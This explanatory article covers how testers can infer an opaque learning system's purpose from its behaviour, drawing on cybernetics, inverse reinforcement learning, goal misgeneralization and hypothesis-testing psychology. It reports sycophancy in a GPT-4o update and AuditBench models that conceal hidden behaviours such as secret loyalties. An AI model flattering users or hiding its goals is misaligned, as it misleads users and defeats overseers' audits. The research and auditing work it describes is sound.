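# Can people work out what an opaque learning system is for by choosing its inputs?

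## What it means to find a system's purpose by feeding it inputs

Finding a system's purpose by black-box testing means working out what the system is organised to bring about by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs, without looking inside it. Engineers have long examined sealed equipment this way, and psychologists have studied animals in much the same way. Machine learning systems are newer subjects. Their behaviour comes from a long process of adjustment rather than from rules written by a programmer, so even their makers may be unable to work out their goals by reading the program. How well a person can infer those goals from outside is partly a question of logic and partly one of experiment.

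In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic put online a version of its chatbot Claude that its researchers had altered in one respect. Suppose someone who doesn't know about the alteration tries to work out what the chatbot is for. The person asks how to spend $10, and the chatbot recommends driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it writes about a car eager to cross the bridge in fog. (Both answers come from Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*.) The person then asks for names for a pet pelican, a request Willison tried in a blog post about the same model, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*. The first suggestion is "Golden Gate". The person concludes that the chatbot is trying to get people to visit the bridge.

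That is a sensible guess, and it would predict the next answer fairly well, but it is wrong about why the chatbot answered as it did. Anthropic's researchers had found a combination of neurons in the network that becomes active at a mention or a picture of the bridge, and they had turned up its strength. This change did not reward the chatbot for sending anyone to San Francisco.

The chatbot in this session is a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see but not its inner workings. The person with the notebook is the tester, who chooses the inputs and tries to infer the system's purpose, meaning the result that its behaviour is organised to bring about. The notebook entry can be marked right or wrong only because Anthropic knew what it had done. The ground truth is the purpose that experimenters know and score a tester's answer against.

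### Ashby's sealed box

The classic account of this problem is in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby described an engineer who has to deduce what is inside a sealed box by applying any voltage or shock to its input terminals and observing its output terminals. He took the problem from electrical engineering, where engineers sometimes faced it with real sealed boxes. In one case, a secret bomb-sight had broken down, and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing.

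Ashby's engineer writes down the state of the input and of the output at each moment. Ashby called this record a protocol, and held that whatever anyone can learn about the box from outside is a rearrangement of the protocol and nothing more. One of his examples has two inputs, α and β, and four outputs, f, g, h and j. After seventeen moments the engineer sorts the record by what came next after each output, under each input:

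| Input | after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | no record | h | f |

Each entry in the table held every time its case came up. The table has one gap because g appeared only at the start and never came back. The table gives the box's function, meaning only the rule that leads from the input and present state to the next output. The engineer can use it to predict nearly everything the box will do.

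Two testers could agree about every cell of the table and still disagree about whether the box has a purpose. If the engineer holds the input at α, the box arrives at f from any starting point and stays there. Under β, every recorded path ends at h. One tester could write that the box seeks f under α and h under β, and the other that it simply runs down to rest, like a marble in a bowl.

*Learning human preferences* describes in general terms the gap between a system's behavior and its purpose. With full black-box access, a tester can, at least in principle, learn the system's output for every input. Many internal algorithms could produce those same outputs, though a preference for simple ones helps to choose among them. Simplicity doesn't help in the same way with inferring the agent's beliefs and preferences from its algorithm. That step requires added assumptions, for instance that preferences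 change more slowly than beliefs. How far this limits a tester depends on identifiability, which is whether the available kind of evidence could single out one purpose even in unlimited amounts.

Ashby's engineer also intervenes by choosing the box's inputs, whereas an observer only watches behaviour that arises without them. Intervention lets a tester create situations that might never come up unprompted, but, as Ashby saw, the experimenter and the box then act on each other and form a single system with feedback. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) ruled out intervention because of this feedback in *Can You See How I Learn?*, and instead asked people what they made of recordings of software agents learning. They reasoned that people who actively teach a robot change its behaviour through their own expectations, which makes it hard to tell what those people have understood.

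### Training objective, goal pursued, deployer's aim

The word "purpose" can refer to several things that usually coincide but differed in a failed software update. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such models partly by having them write responses, rating the responses with a set of reward signals, and making highly rated responses more likely. A rule of this kind, which assigns a number to each situation or action, is called a reward function. Training teaches the system to make that number large, so the reward function defines the training objective. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

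OpenAI described the trained model as pursuing the goal of pleasing the user, which included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states a different aim for the company as deployer, which was to help people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. A tester who wrote "it is trying to please me" would have been right about the goal the model pursued, wrong about the company's aim and half right about the training objective. Approval was only one of several training signals, and OpenAI's early assessment was that a combination of changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

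OpenAI's account of the goal is an after-the-fact interpretation by the company that had to explain the behaviour. A video game experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separates the training objective from the goal pursued more cleanly. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

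Someone who watched only the training levels could not have learned which goal the agent had, because "get the coin" and "go right" produce the same run there. Moving the coin distinguished the two goals, but "go right" was still a hypothesis, and the researchers needed further experiments to prefer it to "go to the wall".

Langosco and colleagues also give the inference a mathematical form. Take a recorded run τ and a candidate goal R. The probability of the goal given the run is then

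P(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R),

where p(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that goal would be to produce the run, and η(R) is how plausible the goal was beforehand. In CoinRun the two candidates make the training runs about equally likely, so those runs leave the tester's opinion where it was. Runs with the coin moved shift it sharply. The formula presupposes that the agent has some goal, and Langosco and colleagues check this separately by comparing how well goal-directed agents as a class explain the run with how well arbitrary input-output rules do.

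This kind of split is not inevitable. The CoinRun agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the split can arise when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable result. In the paper's experiments, existing methods that aim to minimise this shortfall were more robust, but they did not always find the policies the theory requires. So even a tester who obtained an ordinarily trained agent's reward function would not yet know the agent's goal.

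The deployer's aim is harder to find, since much of it lies outside the system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding commentary on the EU's AI Act, distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. For example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose may be to help a certain department with certain tasks. The guidelines accept that people may deduce an unstated objective from a system's behaviour. However, typed questions cannot be relied on to reveal which department the provider had in mind. Similarly, one of Ashby's own machines, now known as the Ashby Box, has become the textbook example of a black box, yet Cretu (2019),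 in *Learning the Ashby Box*, had to consult Ashby's journal to find out what it was for, and could say only what its purpose "may have been".

### What counts as success

Studies score testers in different ways, and a good result on one measure need not carry over to another.

The most direct test is to ask people to name the system's purpose. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man under four reward functions: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They gave 100 people automatically generated explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent had. People chose correctly between 22.5% and 53.0% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 25% for guessing. Choosing from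 four goals is easier than the task facing the person with the notebook, who had to think of the answer unaided. An answer counted as correct if it matched the agent's training objective, but as CoinRun showed, an agent may not pursue the objective it was trained on. Towers and colleagues reduced that risk by choosing goals that should lead to visibly different play.

The older test is to predict behaviour on new inputs. Towers and colleagues note that earlier work on explaining such agents mostly asked people to predict the next action. People can do this without referring to a purpose, as Ashby's table shows. They can also name the training objective correctly and still predict wrongly. A tester who says that the CoinRun agent's purpose is to collect the coin will mispredict its behaviour on the first level in which the coin has moved.

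A tester may also notice only that the system has an undisclosed purpose. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. The formal evaluations looked good, and the company went ahead. Noticing a pattern, however, does not show that it reflects a purpose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how users and staff noticed the company's models mentioning goblins more and more often. Traffic records tied the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. To find the cause, staff had to examine the training rewards, one of which favoured answers that mentioned creatures. The goblins were a by-product of training for a playful style, and a tester who inferred an interest in folklore would have repeated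 the mistake about the bridge. Testers also need to be tried on systems without hidden aims, because a tester who suspects every system will catch every hidden aim even if they cannot tell which systems have one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what justifies saying that a machine has goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) observes that people can predict a thing from its physical make-up, or from what it is designed to do, as they do with alarm clocks. When neither is practical, they can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett counts anything this strategy predicts reliably and in volume as a believer in the full sense. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* calls the stance practically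 indispensable for evaluating language models by their behaviour. A tester has to apply the strategy in reverse, by trying out purposes and keeping the one that best predicts what the system does. But Dennett also applies the strategy to chess computers, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground, so a purpose can predict well and still be an illusion that only a further test would expose.

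### The missing experiment

A study that directly measured how well people do this would need a trained black box that keeps learning during the session, a human tester who freely chooses all of its inputs, a request to name its purpose, and a ground truth for scoring the answer. No known study combines all of these, though recent work comes close in different ways. The closest to a free interrogation is *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the models do not admit to when asked. The most effective tools in their tests generated a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation, but the investigator using those tools was an AI agent.

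| Study | Tester | Chooses inputs | System still learning | Names the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | 100 people | no | no | yes, from a list of four |
| Hilpert and colleagues | 9 people, then 34 | no | only in recordings | describes goals; the 34 knew the objectives beforehand |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | yes | no | looks for a hidden behaviour |

Continued learning is the hardest element to supply because the system can change during testing. The European Commission guidelines note that a system which adapts in use may give different results for the same inputs, so a tester who repeats a question is no longer questioning quite the same system. Ashby described the same difficulty with animals, where a rat that has learned a maze cannot return to its untrained state and the psychologist has to use another rat. With software, an experimenter can save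 copies along the way, as Hilpert and colleagues did to make their recordings. A person typing to a single running system that changes in response usually has neither a saved copy nor an untrained replacement.

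## What input-output tests can prove about a goal

Even if a system has stopped learning and a tester can watch it for as long as they like, the tester cannot tell some goals apart. Computer scientists have worked out which ones. Most of their results come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to score well on a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions it could be optimal for.

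In this work, an agent's purpose is the goal it actually pursues, written as a reward function. The tester is usually an algorithm or an idealised experimenter, and the agent normally doesn't learn during the test. The results therefore set limits on what a human tester could achieve, but they don't measure how well people do in practice.

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that arrives one step later worth γ times as much. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's central result in these terms. The policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

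(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π is the table of probabilities of moving between states when following the policy, P_a is the same table for taking action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the policy will collect starting from each state. The condition means that no other action, in any state, would lead on average to a more valuable next state than the policy's action does. Usually a whole region of reward functions meets this condition, and the behaviour alone gives no reason to pick one over another.

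### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

The all-zero reward meets the condition for every policy. If every action earns zero reward, every action is optimal, so the tester can't rule out this reward by watching the agent for longer or in more places.

Rescaling a reward function or adding a constant to it makes no difference to behaviour either. If R fits, so does αR + c, for any positive α and any constant c. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent would behave the same way whether four states were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless, like the choice between counting money in dollars or in cents.

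Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can add to any reward function a bonus for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, of the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

and leave the best policy unchanged. Φ is any function that gives each state a number, rather like its height on a hill. Along a path, the potential of each state enters the sum once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The discounting makes the two cancel. All that survives is −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can do nothing about, so its options keep their order.

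Two different reward functions could make a robot always drive to its charging point. One rewards it only on arrival. The other also rewards each step closer and penalises each step back. If this added reward has the shaping form, no test of an optimal robot can distinguish the two functions, even though a tester might describe them as different purposes, reaching the charger and being near it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling, shaping is the only change to a reward function that is guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour in every environment, so any other difference between two reward functions can affect optimal behaviour in some environment.

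Identifiability therefore comes in degrees. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data of several popular kinds, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of runs, and how much that ambiguity matters for a given use. Someone who only wants to reproduce the robot's behaviour can ignore the shaping bonus, but it may matter to someone who wants to describe the robot's purpose in words.

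### When nobody knows how competent the agent is

All of this assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but their proofs apply to any policy. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p that turns the reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion, and the tester sees only π.

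An agent that always runs to the right may be competent and have a reward R for running right. It may instead have the opposite reward, −R, and always pick the worst available action by that measure. Or it may have no reward and a planner that outputs "run right" regardless. All three accounts predict the same move in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who tried to serve the agent's goal on this evidence could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

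More testing does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's tester already knows what the agent would do in every state. Preferring the simplest account does not help either, if simplicity is measured, as they measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward in any correct account gives the policy, so no correct account can be much shorter than the policy itself. The account with no reward consists of the policy and almost nothing else, so it is close to the minimum length. The competent and perverse accounts need only a few more lines if the competent agent's reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Whatever the true account is, negating both its planner and its reward gives an opposite account of nearly the same length.

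Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the account with no reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the other two.

The weakest step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity actively misleads is the claim that the sensible account of a person is longer than these odd ones. They argue that it must be longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation, but they state this as a conjecture. The argument also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could design a language that expresses the sensible account in a single symbol.

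The tester can settle the matter by making an assumption about how rewards and behaviour are connected. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot supply them. A common one is noisy rationality, under which the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This rules out the perverse agent, because better actions must be more frequent, and it makes consistent choices evidence against the agent with no reward. But if the agent keeps making the same mistake, the tester will read the mistake as a preference. People constantly judge one another's aims and errors and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind.

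Testing a trained agent starts from a better position than testing a stranger's mind, because training pushes an agent towards competence at something. But that competence is still an assumption about the planner, based on how the agent was made and not on its outputs.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to illustrate the alternative of looking inside the system. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. If Alice were a program, an inspector could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. An outsider could more easily let Alice see Bob's cards and watch what she does. This test works only if the outsider assumes that Alice is reasonably rational,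 but given that assumption, changing the situation distinguishes goals that had led to the same action.

### What choosing the environment gains

Amin and Singh made this gain precise. They imagine an agent that always takes a shortest route through a maze to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is mildly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it when a shortest route to x allows. Both explanations predict the same path in the original maze. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route can show that y does attract it. A further maze shows that the agent will settle for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which tells the experimenter something about how rewarding each square is.

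They call ambiguity "experimental" if new environments can remove it, and "representational" if it comes from the reward's scale, an added constant, or the possibility that the reward is constant. Their main theorem is that an experimenter who can build any environment on a fixed set of states can quickly remove all experimental ambiguity, using a two-stage method.

The experimenter begins by pairing off the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so the agent's policy shows which of the two is worth more. A single environment can hold all the pairs, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability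 1 − α. The experimenter raises α if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent stays. The α at which the agent switches gives the state's worth on a scale from 0 to 1.

This method takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments to estimate the value of each of d states to within ε. With 1,024 states, ten rounds find the best state and at most ten more find the worst. Seven rounds of gambles, run in all the other states at once, are then enough to estimate each remaining value to within 0.01.

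The assumptions are strong. The agent must behave optimally in every environment and keep the same reward function throughout. The experimenter must see its whole policy, including what it would do in states it never visits. The reward must depend only on the state, so it cannot include a shaping bonus that varies with the agent's action. Even then, the scale and zero point of the reward stay undetermined. The experimenter also cannot establish that an agent's reward is the same in every state, because such an agent may happen to act as if it wanted something.

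Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to suppose that an experimenter could alter an environment at will. For an experimenter with a limited set of environments, they propose picking at each step the one guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining candidate rewards. They prove that this method does nearly as well as the best possible plan while needing only a logarithmic factor more experiments. They tried the approach on simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

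Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that randomise but choose better actions more often, so the frequencies indicate how much better those actions are. For such agents, behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether two environments differ enough, based on the rank of a matrix built from both. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies how to choose environments one after another for an expert to act in.

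These guarantees depend on what the tester already knows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers a tester who does not know how far ahead the agents look. In a toy problem with two experts, for every pair of discount factors tried, some reward function could reproduce the experts' behaviour. About 40% of those reward functions then did badly on new tasks. Such a tester could therefore reproduce all the observed behaviour and still be wrong about what the agents would do next.

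### Checking a goal takes fewer questions than finding one

Often a tester only needs to know whether an agent's goal agrees with their own. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) designed a "driver's test" for this, a short fixed set of questions that could be given to any agent. The agent passes if everything it might do in pursuit of its own reward would also be optimal under the tester's reward.

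The test starts from the tester's reward function, written as a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as the colour of a square. A computer works out the best policy for that reward. For each state s it then takes a best action a and an inferior action b, and calculates how much of each feature the agent would meet, on average and with discounting, after each of them. Call these totals Φ(s,a) and Φ(s,b). An agent with feature weights w′ agrees with the tester about this choice if

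w′ · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0.

Each such comparison gives one inequality, and an agent that satisfies them all is aligned in that environment. Most of the inequalities are redundant because others imply them, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, removes these. The test consists of the remaining inequalities. If the agent can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can only report how rewarding particular states are, the tester needs at most as many answers as there are features. If it can only say which of two courses of action it prefers, the tester asks it to compare pairs that correspond to the remaining inequalities.

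In one small grid world, the tester's reward was 50 for a green goal square, −1 for each white square and −50 for water. The tester only had to ask whether an agent would rather go to the goal than cross more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water. Any rational agent that answers both questions correctly is aligned in that world, as long as its reward is built from the same features.

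Brown and colleagues then dropped the requirement that the tester be able to write down a reward function. In a driving simulation, they collected preferences between pairs of manoeuvres from a simulated person with a hidden reward, and turned these into a test. The best tests sorted a set of candidate rewards into aligned and misaligned with 100% accuracy, and one of them used only six questions, drawn from 100 collected preferences. In an initial pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. The pilot is the closest the study comes to a human tester, but people supplied only the standard of judgment, and a program chose the questions.

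A tester who can build environments needs only two to check an agent's goal across every environment that shares the same states and reward. Both use the gambles from Amin and Singh's method. In one environment, the gamble in each state is slightly worse than staying under the tester's reward, so an aligned agent should stay everywhere. In the other, the gamble is slightly better, so the agent should gamble everywhere. An agent that does both must value each state within a narrow band around the tester's value. Although the test uses only two environments, the tester must see the agent's entire policy in each.

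All of these guarantees assume that the agent pursues some reward rationally, which lets testers infer the rest of its behaviour from a few answers. Brown and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no finite number of observed actions can establish that a black box is exactly aligned. An agent that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action will pass ten questions in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, and extra questions reduce that chance but never to zero. Behaviour triggered by a rare secret input may also never appear in testing. Brown and colleagues tried three rules of thumb for choosing test states when testers can only ask what an agent would do in a given state. The most accurate, which asks for actions along a few informative routes, came close to perfect in their grid worlds but carries no guarantee.

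### Moving the coin

How much a tester learns about an agent's goal depends on the choice of test. Suppose a tester thinks an agent trained like the one in CoinRun is equally likely to have the goal "get the coin" or "go right". Watching the agent play any number of training levels won't change those odds.

The tester now puts the coin on the agent's left. Suppose that the agent follows its goal 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. It moves right. The probability that its goal is "go right" becomes

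(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90.

After a second informative move to the right, the probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. A move to the left instead would have returned the odds to even. The calculation assumes that the agent's lapses are independent. If the same flaw in its eyesight caused both moves, the second adds much less evidence.

The tester needs more tests when there are more candidate purposes, though not many more. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so 16 candidates need at least four tests, and a million need at least 20. Unreliable answers raise the number, and it may be hard to devise a test that divides the list in half. No number of tests can identify a purpose that isn't on the list.

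In the real CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues had to consider a further candidate goal, "go to the wall". To distinguish it from "go right", they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "go right".

The agent's network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inspected only the critic would have taken the wall to be the goal and wrongly predicted what the agent did on reaching it. Even "go right" may be an incomplete description of the agent's goal, because the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it would have.

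Langosco and colleagues used the same approach on other ambiguities. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues trace such failures to experimental unidentifiability in Amin and Singh's sense. More than one goal fits the training levels, so the levels do not determine which goal the agent will learn, and an observer could not use them to work out which goal it has.

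If that is the cause, more varied training should help, and later studies support this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests that other ways of generating difficult or diverse levels may also work, to the extent that they expose the agent to situations where the intended goal and its stand-in diverge. Nobody had yet studied those methods for this purpose.

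*CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on the usual levels, then let it keep learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without giving it any information about reward there. The agent came to pursue the coin. A tester who examined it straight after its training on the usual levels and recorded its goal as "go right" could have been correct at the time but wrong later.

There is less evidence about agents built on language models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that training on human feedback may reward work for looking correct, and that a small error in the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone notices. One proposed remedy is to have a second model grade each step of the agent's reasoning. According to the review, the evidence for this remedy comes mainly from mathematics problems and does not show that it detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective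 over a long task.

### When a test destroys the evidence

The results so far assume that the tester can return an agent to any state and try again. In 1956 Edward Moore proved a theorem about testing without such resets. As *Inexhaustible uncertainty* presents it, there is a machine for which every pair of internal states can be told apart by some experiment, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

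A machine with three hidden settings, two buttons and a lamp shows how this is possible:

| Starting setting | Press button 1 | Press button 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | lamp stays dark; setting stays A | lamp lights; setting stays A |
| B | lamp stays dark; setting becomes A | lamp stays dark; setting stays B |
| C | lamp lights; setting stays C | lamp stays dark; setting becomes B |

Button 2 distinguishes A from B, button 1 distinguishes B from C, and either button distinguishes A from C. But a tester who doesn't know the setting has to press one of them first. If the tester presses button 1, the lamp stays dark whether the machine started in A or B, and the machine ends up in A either way. No later press can show which of the two it started in. Pressing button 2 first makes it impossible to tell B from C in the same way.

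*Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which an experimenter can precisely measure an electron's position or its velocity but not both. A tester can get around the limit with Moore's machine, though not with an electron, by using two untouched copies in the same setting. The tester presses button 1 on one copy and button 2 on the other, then works out the starting setting from the two lamps together.

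## How people test unknown devices and rules

The mathematical results assume testers who choose their inputs well and draw every conclusion that the outputs allow. Psychologists have studied how ordinary people test things by giving them a hidden rule or an unexplained device and letting them choose what to try. The hidden thing is nearly always a fixed rule that neither learns nor works towards a result, so participants have a correct answer to find but rarely a purpose. The studies measure how well people choose tests and revise their guesses, which someone looking for a purpose also has to do.

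### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and the experimenter said whether each set fitted. The students were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

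Six of the 29 (21%) got it right at their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule, nearly always one that was too narrow, such as "increasing intervals of two". One student never announced a rule. A 19-year-old in her first year had this session:

| Sets she tried | Did they fit? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12; 14 16 18; 20 22 24; 1 3 5 | yes | start with any number and add two each time |
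| 2 6 10; 1 50 99 | yes | the middle number is the mean of the other two |
| 3 10 17; 0 3 6 | yes | neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount |
| 12 8 4 | no | always add the same number |
| 1 4 9 | yes | any three numbers in order of magnitude |

Her last rule was right, and she reached it after 17 minutes. Every set in the first four rows has equal steps, even 12 8 4, so none of them could show her that equal steps were unnecessary. She learned that her rules were wrong only because the experimenter told her after she announced each one, which nobody does for someone testing a real black box. Trying 1 4 9 at the start would have ruled out all four wrong rules.

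Her second and third rules are almost the same rule in different words. Three students reworded a rule like this, apparently believing they had changed the hypothesis itself. Wason compared them to a magician who blames a failed spell on how he pronounced it.

The six students who were right first time tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while the students who got it wrong tried fewer than four. The successful students also tried a higher proportion of sets that conflicted with their own stated reasons. Their average ratio of conflicting sets to agreeing sets was 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others. A single correction helped many students. Of the 13 who announced just one wrong rule, ten got it right at the next attempt and three made no further announcement. But in more than half of all cases, students who had just heard that a rule was wrong next tried a set that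 still obeyed it.

### When it makes sense to test what you expect

Psychologists often cite this result as evidence of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that the students were doing something more reasonable, which they called positive testing. A positive test tries a case that should have the property if the guess is right. Such a test can still go against the guess, and whether it ever will depends on how the guess overlaps with the truth. Suppose the tester's guess is "increasing by two":

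| True rule | Sets that obey the guess | Sets that break the guess |
|---|---|---|
| any increasing numbers | always fit, so they never expose the error | 2 4 7 fits and exposes the error |
| three even numbers | 1 3 5 doesn't fit and exposes the error | 4 6 2 fits and exposes the error |
| consecutive even numbers | 1 3 5 doesn't fit and exposes the error | never fit, so they never expose the error |

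Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to expose an error when the tester doesn't know how guess and truth overlap. Let p(t) be the share of all possible inputs that have the property, and p(h) the share that the guess picks out. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test exposes an error, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does, meaning a test of a case outside the guess. Then

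z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h).

If the guess is about the right size, p(h) equals p(t), and this reduces to z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p(t))/p(t). Positive tests are therefore more likely to expose a wrong guess whenever fewer than half of the inputs have the property. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs set off an alarm, and a tester's guess also picks out 100, of which 60 are correct. A randomly chosen positive test has a 40% chance of exposing the error. Only 40 of the other 900 inputs would expose it, so a randomly chosen negative test has a chance of about 4%.

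People mostly investigate uncommon things, such as diseases and faults, so positive testing is often a good habit. Wason's rule was also uncommon, since only about one in six random sets of three numbers is in increasing order, but the students' guesses were too narrow. "Increasing by two" covers a tiny part of the true rule, and every set that fits it also fits the rule. The chance that a positive test would disprove the guess, z⁺, is therefore zero, and a student could go on getting confirming results forever.

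A guess about a purpose can be too narrow in the same way. Suppose a shopping chatbot secretly favours one manufacturer, and a tester who has seen it recommend that manufacturer's running shoes decides that its purpose is to sell them. More questions about shoes will keep supporting the guess, but a question about kettles would show that the guess is too narrow.

A change of wording can get people to test examples that don't fit their guess. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 version of Wason's task in which Tweney and colleagues labeled increasing sets of numbers "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of "right" and "wrong". People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they did much better. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover, so when they tried a set they expected to be MED, they were also testing a set that didn't fit their guess about DAX.

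### BigTrak and the unexplained key

A device that moves gives its tester more information than the single yes or no Wason's students received per test. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, used BigTrak, a six-wheeled toy tank with a keypad on top. A user types in up to 16 instructions, such as going forward five feet or firing twice, and the tank carries them out. The researchers taught 20 university students every key but one, then gave them up to 45 minutes to find out how the remaining key, RPT, worked. The students all had some programming experience and thought aloud as they worked.

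Nineteen of the 20 students worked out what the RPT key does, after about 20 minutes and 18 programs on average. None of them started with the right kind of idea. After the other keys, a number sets how much or how many times to do something, so 17 students assumed that RPT 3 would repeat something three times. It actually repeats the last three instructions once.

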